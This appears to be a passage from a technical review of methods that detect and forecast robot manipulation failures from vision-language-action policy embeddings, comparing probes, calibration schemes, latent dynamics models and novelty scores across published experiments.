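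| Labels | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new task | LIBERO-X, new combination | LIBERO-X, new skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| Onset | 45.4 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Whole rollout | 52.0 | 43.8 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Post-onset | 50.2 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 17.0 |

A "new combination" task combines familiar skills, objects and positions in a way absent from the training tasks, while a "new skill" task requires a type of behaviour, such as pressing buttons, that was excluded from training. On new combinations, probes trained on pre-onset labels and whole-rollout labels perform similarly. On new skills, probes trained on whole-rollout labels do no better than chance, while those trained on pre-onset labels do modestly better. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, pre-onset labels ranked third, but the standard deviation across splits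 was about 21 points, so the ranking is weak evidence.

These results support pre-onset labels only for early warning, because alarms after the onset earn no credit. A probe trained to recognise a dropped bowl may do so perfectly and still score badly. The ablation therefore doesn't show which labels are best for stopping a robot that has already gone wrong.

The size of the gap may also depend on other design choices. SAFE-LSTM also uses whole-rollout labels, and in the same tests it reached 30.1 on new skills, compared with 21.6 for VLA-TuG with those labels. The two systems differ in how they are trained and how they set the threshold.

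### Onset labels from Gemini

Pre-onset training relies on failure times that Podolinsky and colleagues obtained from Gemini (gemini-3.5-flash). The model first processes the whole video and returns the type of failure and an approximate time. It then processes a slowed-down clip around that time and selects a single frame. If the robot's only failure is being too slow, the model marks the end of the rollout as the failure time.

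The same labels train the probe and determine whether its alarms count as early, so a systematic error by Gemini would affect both. To check how much the exact time matters, the experimenters moved every failure time one or two seconds later and rescored the detectors without retraining them. VLA-TuG's rank on LIBERO-X didn't change. On the real robot, VLA-TuG had led by less than one point, and SAFE-LSTM overtook it with a one-second shift. The experimenters didn't test earlier failure times, which would turn some early alarms into late ones.

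### Naming the type of failure

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure. Its labels distinguish ten types, including a failed grasp, a wrong destination and a lack of progress. In LIBERO-X, where the monitored policy is GR00T, the robot acts on the wrong object in 37% of failures. Podolinsky and colleagues merge rare types and average the accuracy over the remaining ones, so that a probe can't score well by always predicting the most common type.

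At its first alarm, the probe identifies the correct failure type in 26% of failures on new tasks and 20% on new skills, compared with 14% by chance. The correct type is among its top three predictions in 60% and 56% of failures, respectively, compared with 43% by chance. On unseen real-robot tasks, its top prediction is correct 22% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. These accuracies are too low to choose a specific correction with confidence, though the predictions could help rule some out.

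Training on whole-rollout labels identified the type of failure more accurately than training on pre-onset labels in all three LIBERO-X settings with unseen tasks, by margins that ranged from slight to clear, probably because the steps after a mistake show what the mistake was. Training the probe to name the type didn't consistently improve its alarms. On new skills, a version that only predicted failure had an area of 43.6, compared with 39.0 for the full version.

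### Calibrating two error rates at once

Podolinsky and colleagues use a method called Learn-then-Test to calibrate a threshold against targets for both false alarms and early detection. For each of 181 thresholds in a grid, they test the hypothesis that the threshold violates at least one of the targets. They keep the thresholds for which the calibration data reject that hypothesis, then choose the one that catches the most failures early.

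This procedure is demanding. Suppose the calibration set has 80 successes and 100 failures, and the engineer wants at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection. Because the procedure tests so many thresholds, each has to pass at a significance level of 0.0025. For a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 20%, the chance of six or fewer alarms in 80 successes is 0.0018, and the chance of seven or fewer is 0.0053. A threshold can therefore pass only if it raises at most six false alarms (7.5%). By the same calculation for early detection, it must also catch at least 50 of the 100 failures in time.

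For targets of 20% and 35%, the procedure found an acceptable threshold in 7 of 14 runs on LIBERO-X. In those runs, both targets held on new rollouts of seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm target held in 71% of the runs and the early-detection target in 57%. With a false-alarm target of 10%, the procedure found no acceptable threshold in any run.

Conformal calibration for false alarms alone, also with a 20% target, met its target on unseen tasks in only 21% of runs. Much of the difference from Learn-then-Test is a safety margin, however. With a 10% target, the conformal method had false-alarm rates of 9% on seen tasks and 16% on unseen ones, about the same as Learn-then-Test with a 20% target (10% and 16%). Early detection rates were also similar, although the conformal averages cover all 14 runs and the Learn-then-Test averages cover only the seven that passed. The more distinctive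 benefit of Learn-then-Test is that it returns no threshold when the probe isn't good enough.

### From an alarm to an intervention

An early alarm is useful only if something can still prevent the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrate several simple corrections. After an alarm for a failed grasp, for example, the system pauses the policy, moves the gripper sideways and resumes the policy. They show individual rescued rollouts but don't measure how much the corrections raise the success rate.

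*AEGIS* (2026) uses the alarm to switch to another policy. SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, controls the robot by default, and a probe computes a risk score from its internal activations, averaged over the action chunk. When the score passes a conformal threshold, a stronger policy takes over at the next chunk boundary and keeps control only while the alarm persists. *AEGIS* limits the number of takeovers per rollout. Neither policy needs retraining. A false alarm mainly wastes computing time, so the threshold can be lower than in a system that stops the robot.

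### Finding the failing steps with fewer labels

*FailureSpot* trains a probe to score individual steps while limiting how much video people have to annotate. It first computes rough labels from the policy's actions, using the disagreement between overlapping action chunks and the average size of the movements, both smoothed over time. The probe learns to predict these labels from the policy's embeddings. People then label only the rollouts on which the probe is most uncertain, measured by the average entropy of its outputs, and the probe is trained again with those labels. With 150 rollouts of three seen tasks and a budget of 15%, people label at most about two dozen rollouts.

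The annotators also mark mistakes that the robot recovers from. A successful rollout can therefore contain failing steps, which a single label per rollout can't represent.

The rough labels alone can be misleading. For π0, a probe trained only on them had a step-level ROC-AUC of 31% on unseen tasks, well below guessing. One likely reason is that large movements raise the rough failure score if its weights are positive, whereas a stuck arm barely moves. Adding annotations raised the ROC-AUC to 78% when the rollouts were chosen at random and 91% when the most uncertain ones were chosen. With the same uncertainty-based selection, a probe that started from whole-rollout labels instead of the rough, action-based ones reached 80%. The rough labels are therefore useful for π0's initial probe training, but most of the improvement comes from the annotations.

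The method was much less effective on OpenVLA. Its rollout-level ROC-AUC on unseen tasks was 50% with an MLP and 56% with an LSTM. *FailureSpot* attributes this to OpenVLA's single-step predictions, which leave no overlapping chunks to compare.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* needs no step labels. Its first loss requires the highest score in a failed rollout to exceed the highest score in a successful one by a margin. The second finds the largest jump in score within the failed rollout, treats it as the start of the failure, and requires the average score from there on to exceed the average before it.

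These losses treat the five outputs from the earlier example (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9) very differently from SAFE-MLP's loss. If the highest output in a successful rollout is 0.3, the failed rollout's peak is 0.6 higher. The largest jump is at step 4, and the outputs average 0.13 before that step and 0.85 from that step on. Both differences exceed a margin of 0.5, so both losses are zero and training doesn't change the low scores at the start.

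The probe's own scores define the onset of failure, so the probe could in principle pick the wrong event, such as the moment the gripper closes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that the jump in the scores closely matches the annotated onset and that balanced accuracy improves by up to 11.7% over the strongest competing classifier. The probe's alarms come near the onset, so they are better suited to stopping a failing robot than to preventing the mistake.

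### Predicting the outcome step by step

A probe that predicts whether a rollout will eventually fail resembles a value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates the expected outcome from the current state. *Asking for Help* (Gokmen, Ho and Khansari, 2023) used value approximation to predict when policies trained by imitation would fail.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) applies a standard method for learning value functions to VLA embeddings. *SAFE* compares the prediction at every step with the final outcome. The temporal-difference method compares it with the prediction at the next step and uses the outcome $y$ only at the end:

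$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(f_\theta(h_t) - f_{\theta^-}(h_{t+1})\right)^2 + \left(f_\theta(h_T) - y\right)^2.$$

Here $h_t$ denotes the policy's internal features at step $t$, and $f_{\theta^-}$ is an older copy of the probe, updated only occasionally to keep the training target stable.

Suppose ten rollouts pass through state B, and two of them fail. One of the failed rollouts reached B from state A, which no other rollout visited. Training on final outcomes would assign A a failure probability of 1, based on that single rollout. The temporal-difference method assigns A the same probability as B, 0.2, because A led to B. This should reduce the influence of chance outcomes in small datasets.

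The method relies on the embedding of B containing everything that affects what happens next. If the robot knocked the target object out of view in state A and the embedding of B doesn't reflect this, then 0.2 is far too low and the final outcome was the better indicator.

### Training on altered scenes and instructions

Unlike the methods above, which change the labels or the loss, *SAFECAST* keeps the *SAFE* probe and changes the rollouts. It adds distractor objects or clutter to the scene, or rewords the instruction with ChatGPT, and then runs the policy again. It adds the new rollouts, called contrast sets, to the training data, the calibration data or both. It also discards candidate training rollouts whose movements closely resemble those of a rollout already selected.

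With both changes, the method's ROC-AUC measure rose from 0.33 to 0.45 for π0 in simulation, from 0.26 to 0.38 for π0 on a real robot, and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST on the real robot. The largest increase, from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA in simulation, was not statistically significant.

These values are not comparable with other ROC-AUC figures, because *SAFECAST* computes the area from the alarms at nine calibrated threshold settings. Under this measure, a detector that always predicts failure scores 0 instead of 0.5. Changing only the calibration data raised the score for simulated π0 from 0.33 to 0.44, so the measure depends on where the thresholds lie as well as on how well the probe ranks rollouts.

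Contrast sets also raised the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, from 0.41 to 0.54 for π0 on the real robot, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. They therefore improved the probe under altered conditions without making it a reliable detector. They also don't restore the conformal guarantee, since the altered rollouts only approximate those the robot will produce in use.

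### Failure in general or one policy's habits

A probe can do well on unseen tasks without having learned anything about failure in general if the policy fails in the same way on every task, because the probe only needs to detect that behaviour. Besides the swinging of π0-FAST and the freezing of OpenVLA, *FailureSpot* reports that π0 tends to repeat unsuccessful grasps.

The results in *SAFE* fit this explanation fairly well. SAFE-MLP had almost the same ROC-AUC on seen and unseen LIBERO tasks for OpenVLA and π0, but on the more varied Franka tasks its ROC-AUC was 23 points lower for unseen tasks than for seen ones. The range of training tasks may matter too. When *FailureSpot* trained SAFE-MLP on three LIBERO tasks instead of seven, its ROC-AUC on unseen tasks was 55% for OpenVLA, compared with 73% in the original tests. Other differences between the set-ups could also have contributed.

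A probe may also learn which tasks or starting scenes tend to end in failure. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, SAFE-MLP caught 40% of failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly done anything. Such early predictions can be useful, but they reflect the task or scene rather than trouble in execution. In the Franka data, every task has equal numbers of successes and failures, so the probe's ROC-AUC of 87% on seen tasks must come from something other than the task's identity. Some of it may come from recognising finished tasks, since those rollouts continue for a fixed time after the robot succeeds, and the failure scores in two successful examples stop rising once the task is done.

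VLA-TuG's results on new skills are harder to attribute to familiarity with the task. Its area of 39, compared with 20 for guessing, suggests that some warning signs carry over to behaviours absent from training. But on the real robot, the area on unseen tasks was only 26, with a standard deviation of 12.

A probe that learns patterns specific to one policy may be acceptable to an engineer who monitors just that policy, because it only has to recognise how that policy fails. This becomes a problem when the policy changes. In *SAFE*, two versions of the same model trained for different robots had different feature spaces, and each needed its own detector. Retraining the detector takes seconds or minutes, but someone first has to collect and label failures from the new policy.

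A new kind of failure is a more serious problem, because the probe has no labelled examples of it to learn from. *SAFE*, *FailureSpot* and Podolinsky and colleagues all hold out tasks rather than types of failure, so their experiments test this only indirectly. The failure-type labels for VLA-TuG would allow a direct test, such as removing every wrong-object failure from the training set and measuring how many the probe still detects.

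## Forecasting failure with a learned latent dynamics model

A probe on present features can only detect problems that those features already reflect. Suppose a robot holds a glass above a table, and the next action chunk will carry it past the edge. The current scene looks like one from a successful run, and it would be harmless if the planned actions moved the glass away from the edge. On the third view of failure, a detector should therefore predict the embeddings that the planned actions will produce and score those.

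We don't yet know how often failure stays hidden like this. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a linear probe on OpenVLA's present activations while a black rectangle covered part of the image. Within failed rollouts, the probe ranked the last steps before the failure above earlier ones with a ROC-AUC of 97%, so present activations can give strong warning of failure. However, the training and test rollouts shared tasks, starting states and random seed. With a threshold, the probe also raised 3.3 warnings per rollout when nothing covered the image.

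### From the present embedding to a forecast

A latent dynamics model combines an encoder with a transition model $T$, which predicts the next embedding from the present embedding $z_t$ and an action $a_t$. For a longer forecast, the model feeds its own prediction back in:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = T(z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+2} = T(\hat z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \ \ldots$$

The latent dynamics model predicts future embeddings, which a failure classifier or novelty score then evaluates. The model doesn't generate future camera images, which saves a lot of computation.

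In the glass example, suppose the embedding is a single number, the distance in centimetres from the glass to the table's edge, and $T(z, a) = z + a$. The glass is at 10, and the policy plans four moves of $-3$. The forecast is 7, 4, 1, −2, and a classifier trained to flag negative values raises an alarm before the robot moves. If the policy had planned four moves of $+3$, the current embedding would still be 10, but the forecast would end at 22.

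The encoder needs some training signal besides predictability. If it mapped every image to the same vector, the transition model could predict future vectors perfectly, but the forecast would be worthless. To avoid this, some of the systems below also train the encoder to produce good actions or reconstruct images, and others freeze a pretrained encoder.

### Forecasts trained on human interventions

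Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) built an early robot monitor of this kind in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*. They trained the policy and transition model together in a shared embedding space, so the monitor can simulate the policy as well as the world. The policy picks an action for the predicted embedding, the transition model predicts the result, and the cycle repeats for ten steps.

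The same action can have several outcomes, so the transition model is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an extra network takes the actual next embedding and produces a small random code that summarises what the state and action alone couldn't determine, such as whether an object slipped. At runtime the outcome is unknown, so the monitor draws the code at random. Each draw gives a different future, and the monitor simulates 200 of them and averages their scores.

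It scores the simulated futures in two ways. One score is the distance to the nearest embedding from the human demonstrations. The other comes from a failure classifier, which triggers a request for help only if 5 of the last 10 steps look like failures.

The classifier's failure labels come from human takeovers, so the robot doesn't have to fail. In the first round of deployment, a person watches every rollout and takes over when something looks wrong. The states just before each takeover become the "failure" examples. The classifier has separate classes for normal operation and for the person's corrections, because corrections happen in similar states to failures. From the second round on, the person watches only when the monitor alerts them, and the new interventions become training data for the next round.

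Liu and colleagues tested the system on two simulated and two real tasks. The table compares it with ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that combines disagreement among several policies with a learned estimate of risk. Success is measured with human help after three rounds. Overlap is the number of steps that both the monitor and a person marked as failing, divided by the number that either marked.

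| Task | Success, forecast monitor | Success, ThriftyDAgger | Overlap, forecast monitor | Overlap, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100% | 88% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Threading (simulated) | 99% | 78% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 93% | 58% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 83% | 70% | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The experimenters kept the number of interventions similar across methods, so the higher success rates suggest that the monitor triggered interventions at better moments. However, its choices matched the human's on only a minority of the marked steps. Only one person supervised each task, and the classifier, unlike the other methods, learned from the same kind of human judgement used to measure this overlap.

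These results also don't show how much the forecast contributes. The ablation removes either the failure classifier or the novelty score, and the full system beats both reduced versions. It doesn't include a version that applies the same two scores to the current embedding.

### A fleet monitor that ignores the actions

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to many tasks in a system called Sirius-Fleet. All the tasks share one visual world model, which is trained to reconstruct camera images and to predict the next embedding from the last ten, then frozen. Each task has its own failure classifier, again trained on labels from human interventions, and its own PCA-k-means novelty score.

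The transition model receives only past embeddings, so it predicts what usually follows a similar scene. The abstract, however, describes the world model as predicting the outcomes of future actions. Past embeddings can be enough when the recent motion shows where the robot is heading, as when a glass has been moving steadily towards the edge, but the model can't distinguish between two plans that start from the same history.

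The novelty threshold adapts to the policy. For a task that needs few interventions, Sirius-Fleet should tolerate larger distances, so that people get fewer requests. The threshold is a percentile of normal distances,

$$\theta = 95.2 - 17.7\,e^{-3.2\,p},$$

where the paper defines $p$ as the share of human intervention. Read that way, the formula does the opposite of what the text describes, since a task with no interventions gets the 77.5th percentile and one under full human control the 94.5th. The accompanying plot has the share of autonomous operation on its horizontal axis, which is probably the intended $p$.

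Sirius-Fleet covered 12 simulated kitchen tasks and 10 real ones. Over three rounds, success with human help exceeded 95% in both settings, and the policy's success without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real robot. The monitor's agreement with human interventions varied widely between tasks. For setting up a coffee mug, the overlap accuracy was 87% with the failure classifier alone, 85% with novelty alone and 99% with both. For turning off a tap, it was 39%, 11% and 45%, respectively.

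Training on many tasks made the forecasts more accurate. On each of the five tasks for which the paper gives figures, a model trained on that task alone had 1.3 to 2.7 times the squared error of the shared world model. Neither this paper nor the earlier one compares the forecasts with scores computed on the current embedding.

### Warning time against forecast error

A longer forecast gives an earlier warning but a less reliable one, because each prediction builds on the errors of the previous one. Suppose the error in the embedding is 0.05 at first and grows by 20% with each step. After $n$ steps it is

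$$0.05 \times 1.2^n,$$

which is 0.12 after five steps, 0.31 after ten and 1.9 after twenty.

Whether an error of 0.31 is a problem depends on how far failure moves the embedding. If failing and normal futures lie 0.5 apart and the threshold is halfway between them, any error below 0.25 leaves the forecast on the correct side. The error is 0.21 at eight steps and 0.26 at nine, so the limit is eight steps. Halving the initial error would raise the limit to 12 steps, and halving the growth rate would raise it to 16. At ten steps per second, eight steps last 0.8 seconds. If the policy takes three steps to compute a new plan, half a second remains for the correction.

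Averaging over 200 simulated futures removes much of the randomness in the forecast, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all the futures share. Averaging can also hide a real risk. If one future in five has a failure score of 0.95 and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.23. Liu, Dass and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6, so their monitor would not raise an alarm despite a 20% chance of failure.

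### Three signals from one model

A latent dynamics model can supply three kinds of alarm, which papers don't always keep apart.

| Signal | How the detector computes it | When it is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure | failure classifier or novelty score on the forecast embedding | before the robot acts | disturbances that nothing in the present scene or plan reveals |
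| Model disagreement | spread among several models' forecasts for the same state and action | before the robot acts | errors that all the models share |
| Forecast mismatch | distance between the forecast and the embedding observed later | after the robot acts | failures that the model forecast correctly |

Suppose the arm snags on a cable after its first move, so the glass is at 7 when the forecast was 4. A distance of 7 is ordinary, but the mismatch of 3 shows that something has gone wrong. But if the model correctly forecasts that the glass will go over the edge, the mismatch is zero, and a detector that relied on mismatch alone would miss the fall.

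### Checking the forecast against what happens

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) uses the mismatch between forecast and observed embeddings to monitor a VLA while it executes a chunk of 50 actions. Only the monitor receives new images during the chunk. A frozen video encoder turns each image into an embedding, and a transition model predicts the next few embeddings from the remaining actions. When a new image arrives, the monitor compares its embedding with the forecast, then restarts the forecast from that embedding, so errors have little time to grow.

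Forecasts five steps ahead are normally less accurate than forecasts one step ahead. The monitor therefore standardises each mismatch against forecasts of the same length from successful rollouts. A mismatch of 0.12 might be one standard deviation above average at five steps but nine at one step. Contact with an object or a briefly hidden view can cause a harmless spike, so a small network then processes the recent mismatches together. This network trains on failed and deliberately disturbed rollouts as well as successful ones, so *CheckVLA* is not a success-only detector.

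In the paper's illustration, an object slips at step 15, the risk score crosses its threshold at step 20, and the policy's new plan takes effect at step 23. Without the monitor, the policy would not receive a new image until step 50.

To test the monitor, the experimenters introduced physical disturbances in 12 simulated household tasks. They counted an alarm as timely if it came after the disturbance but early enough for a new plan to start while recovery was still possible. The results are therefore not comparable with early detection rates.

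| Version of the monitor | Timely alarms |
|---|---|
| Full version | 77.9% |
| Forecast not restarted at each image | 62.8% |
| Forecast without the actions | 48.6% |
| Forecast trained with shuffled actions | 37.9% |

All four had false-alarm rates close to 5%. The actions matter so much because a robot's own movements constantly change the image. Without the actions, the model can't distinguish the intended result of a movement from a sign of trouble. A probe on the policy's features gave timely alarms in 68.6% of cases, but it produced a score only when the policy was called, so it couldn't use the images that arrived during a chunk.

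Replanning in response to these alarms also improved the policy. The full system averaged a 36.1% success rate on 50 household tasks, compared with 27.6% when the policy replanned at fixed intervals with nearly the same number of policy calls. Better timing accounts for 3.9 percentage points of this gain, and the rest came from other changes, including a memory of completed steps.

The conformal cap on false alarms covers only the first alarm in a rollout, because the calibration rollouts contain no changes of plan. All the experiments ran in simulation, where images, timing and disturbances are easier to control than on a real robot.

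*VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also uses mismatch to interrupt a chunk. Its small dynamics model works on the VLA's own frozen visual features, so it doesn't need a separate encoder.

### How much the planned actions add

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison missing from the two earlier intervention-based systems. The method first trains a detector to detect failure from the current image. The training labels depend on each rollout's final outcome, staying at 0 throughout a success and rising steadily from 0 to 1 over a failure. The method then freezes the detector and trains a second network to predict how a planned action chunk will change the detector's embedding. The same failure classifier scores both the current and predicted embeddings. The second network predicts the embedding at the end of the forecast in a single pass, without feeding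 its own predictions back in.

The main measure averages two quantities. The first is the share of successful rollouts without an alarm. The second is the share of each failed rollout that remains when the alarm comes, with zero for a missed failure. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that always raises it at the first step.

| Policy and benchmark | Present only | Forecast only | Alarm from either |
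|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 |

The forecast does better in all four settings, but by at most 0.014, and the standard deviations over three training runs range from 0.005 to 0.021. Combining the two improves results slightly more. Part of the combined detector's advantage comes from having two ways to raise an alarm, which makes alarms earlier but also allows more false ones. If each branch has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can reach 10%.

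In one of two ablations that appear to give the actions a much larger role, setting every action to zero during training and testing lowered the forecast's score on OpenVLA from 0.683 to 0.520. That drop can't be taken as the value of knowing the actions, because this version of the network trained badly. The network adds a predicted change to the present embedding, so it would have matched the present-only detector's score of 0.671 by predicting no change.

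In the other ablation, the experimenters gave the trained network actions from a different rollout of the same task. Its score fell to 0.618, so the network uses the actions. But the error in its predicted embedding rose by only 7%, which suggests that it bases its forecast mostly on the present scene.

On a real robot, the combined detector scored best at stacking plates and picking up cubes, while the MLP probe from *SAFE* scored slightly higher at folding cloth (0.624 against 0.603). Forecasting brought a small gain and added only 14 milliseconds to a 67-millisecond policy call. Liu, Qing and colleagues also mention two concurrent systems. Foresight detects failures from the features of an action-conditioned world model, and ContactGuard applies a failure probe to the embedding predicted for the moment after contact.

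The large effect of the actions in *CheckVLA* is compatible with their small effect in *ReAP*. Detecting mismatches requires an exact prediction of what should have changed, while a failure monitor can often detect a bad situation from the present image, in which case the forecast adds little.

### When the forecast itself is wrong

The obvious objection to forecasting is that the dynamics model learns from recorded rollouts, so it is least reliable in states the robot has rarely visited, where some of the worst failures happen.

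In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car but left out every run in which the car entered a certain forbidden region. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A failure classifier applied to that forecast would not detect a failure. A novelty score would not flag it either, because the predicted embedding looks like an ordinary one.

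They use the model's uncertainty to warn of failure. To estimate it, they train several networks to predict the next embedding, using the same data but different starting weights. The networks learn similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but their predictions can differ elsewhere.

Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution, and the disagreement is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones. For two networks with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\delta$ apart, the version of entropy they use gives

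$$u = \log 2 - \log\left(1 + e^{-\delta^2/4\sigma^2}\right).$$

If both networks predict that the glass will be 4 cm from the edge, the disagreement is zero, whether $\sigma$ is 1 or 3. If they agree on a large $\sigma$, the outcome is random, and more data wouldn't change that. If one predicts 4 cm and the other 0 cm, the disagreement is 0.67 with $\sigma = 1$ and 0.20 with $\sigma = 3$, because wide predictions overlap even when their centres differ.

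Seo and colleagues build this signal into a latent safety filter, which can override the policy as well as raise an alarm. The filter relies on a value function $V$, trained inside the world model:

$$V(z_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t) + \gamma\,\min\left\{\ell(z_t),\ \max_{a} V(\hat z_{t+1})\right\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is positive in safe states and negative in failures, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. The minimum keeps the worst moment of the trajectory, and the maximum assumes the best possible action at every step, so a negative value means failure is unavoidable even with perfect control. The filter keeps the policy's action if the value after it would still be well above zero, and otherwise substitutes a safer one. To include uncertainty, the method replaces $\ell$ with $\min\{\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive scale, so a transition counts as a failure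 whenever the disagreement $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. Conformal calibration on familiar rollouts sets $\epsilon$.

In a test where the training data contained no failures, the resulting filter recognised 95% of the car's unsafe states and 93% of its safe ones. A density model recognised 56% of the unsafe states from the embedding alone and 87% when it also received the action. Much of the filter's improvement over the embedding-only model therefore comes from judging the state and action together, and a smaller part comes from the ensemble. Raising the filter's threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it recognised from 95% to 43%.

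The second test is closer to ordinary manipulation. A simulated arm has to pull the middle block from a stack of three without the top one falling off. The test uses 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Policy overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Predicted failure only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes, novelty only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
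| Predicted failure and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Predicted failure and total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding disagreement to predicted failure reduces failures from 30% to 20%, which supports the reply to the objection. Less than half of the prevented failures become successes, and the rest run out of time. The filter also overrides the policy about five times as often. This trade-off is worthwhile where a fallen block does damage. In the last row, the filter doesn't separate disagreement from ordinary randomness. It prevents slightly more failures but stops the robot from finishing more than a quarter of its attempts.

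On a real robot playing Jenga, the filter also reduced tower collapses when the experimenters replayed 50 action sequences that had previously knocked the tower over. The 720 training rollouts included 90 failures, so not every type of collapse was new.

Disagreement is only a partial safeguard. The networks share their training data and encoder, so they can agree on a wrong forecast, and Seo and colleagues note that predictions can be inaccurate even for familiar transitions. The ensemble is also separate from the world model whose errors it is meant to reveal. The filter assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs, which excludes cases like the person tugging at the towel in Xu and colleagues' hardware tests. A mismatch signal could respond to the tug only after it happened.

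## Does an unfamiliar state mean the robot will fail?

Density models, distances and random network distillation all measure how much a state differs from those in successful runs. Their scores work as warnings only if unfamiliar states usually lead to failure and familiar ones to success. The table gives an example of each combination of familiarity and outcome, including the two that break this assumption.

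| | The robot fails | The robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar state | A rope that the robot should fold into a pretzel is twisted, and springs back when the robot puts it down. | A towel starts out crumpled, next to a spatula that the policy has never encountered, and the robot folds it anyway. |
| Familiar state | The nut starts in its usual place but slips out of the gripper. | The towel lies flat, as in the demonstrations, and the robot folds it. |

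A novelty detector raises an alarm for both examples in the top row, although only the rope example is a failure. It raises no alarm for either example in the bottom row, at least until the nut has slipped.

### The ceiling on a perfect novelty detector

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts. In 200 of them the situation is unfamiliar, and 120 of these fail. Of the 800 familiar attempts, 80 fail. A perfect novelty detector flags exactly the 200 unfamiliar attempts, so it catches 120 of the 200 failures (60%) and raises a false alarm in 80 of the 800 successes (10%). Its ROC-AUC is 75%. A better density model or distance measure can't improve these figures, because the detector already separates unfamiliar attempts from familiar ones without error.

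The example treats each state as either novel or familiar, but real novelty scores vary by degree. A graded score helps if failure becomes more likely as states become stranger. If the 100 strangest rollouts contained 90 of the failures, an alarm set off only by those rollouts would catch 45% of all failures with a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

How well a novelty detector can predict failure also depends on how much of the robot's work is unfamiliar. The objection in *SAFE* concerns the extreme case, where every rollout brings a new task. A perfect novelty detector would then flag every rollout, which predicts failure no better than guessing.

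*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports the success rates needed for the same calculation on three simulated tasks. The experimenters altered only some of the scenes, for example by changing the size of the blocks. The last two columns show how a detector would perform if it flagged every altered scene and no others.

| Task | Failures, altered scenes | Failures, unaltered scenes | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
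|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 129 of 300 | 11 of 100 | 92% | 66% |
| Stacking | 384 of 600 | 80 of 200 | 83% | 64% |
| PushT | about 106 of 150 | 90 of 150 | 54% | 42% |

Failure was more common in altered scenes on every task, but a detector that predicted failure in every altered scene and success in every unaltered one would have a balanced accuracy of only 56% to 63%. An altered scene isn't always unfamiliar to the policy, since a slightly larger block may look ordinary to it. The figures therefore limit only how well failure can be predicted from the experimenters' changes, and a score updated during the rollout can do better.

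### Failures that begin in familiar states

A novelty detector may still catch some of the 80 failures in familiar situations. Xu and colleagues point out that imitation learning uses successful demonstrations, so failed trajectories are out-of-distribution. This is plausible for a whole rollout, because a run that matched the successful ones from start to finish would also have succeeded. But a detector that scores a few steps at a time may find nothing unusual until the mistake has happened. Xu and colleagues' detector caught failures in unchanged scenes, and in their example from the Square task, it raised the alarm when the nut slipped from the gripper.

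Suppose that 50 of the 80 familiar failures lead to an unfamiliar state, such as a nut lying on the table. The detection rate then rises from 60% to 85%, but the early detection rate can't exceed 60%, because the 50 additional alarms all come after the mistake. If 72 of the 720 familiar successes also pass through an unfamiliar state and recover, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 19%.

Unfamiliar conditions can also be invisible at first. In the pretzel task, the first camera images don't show that the rope is twisted. The twist changes how the rope bends, but this only becomes visible after the robot has put down one end. Twisted ropes accounted for 2 of the 10 failures in that test, and ropes in unusual positions for the other 8.

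An unfamiliar scene can also trigger no alarm until the robot fails. In one crumpled-towel rollout that Xu and colleagues show, the scene was unusual from the start, but the alarm came only when the left arm failed to complete the first fold.

### New towels and old thresholds

In hardware tests by Xu and colleagues, the robot did worse in every unfamiliar scene but still succeeded more often than it failed. Their flow-matching policy folded the flat towel in 96% of rollouts and the unfamiliar crumpled one in 58%. With the unfamiliar green cleaning towel, success at wiping up the spill fell from 90% to 76% for the flow-matching policy and from 82% to 52% for a diffusion policy.

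It isn't clear how unfamiliar the crumpled towel was, because the paper's text says crumpled towels appeared in less than about 15% of the training data, while a figure caption says there were none.

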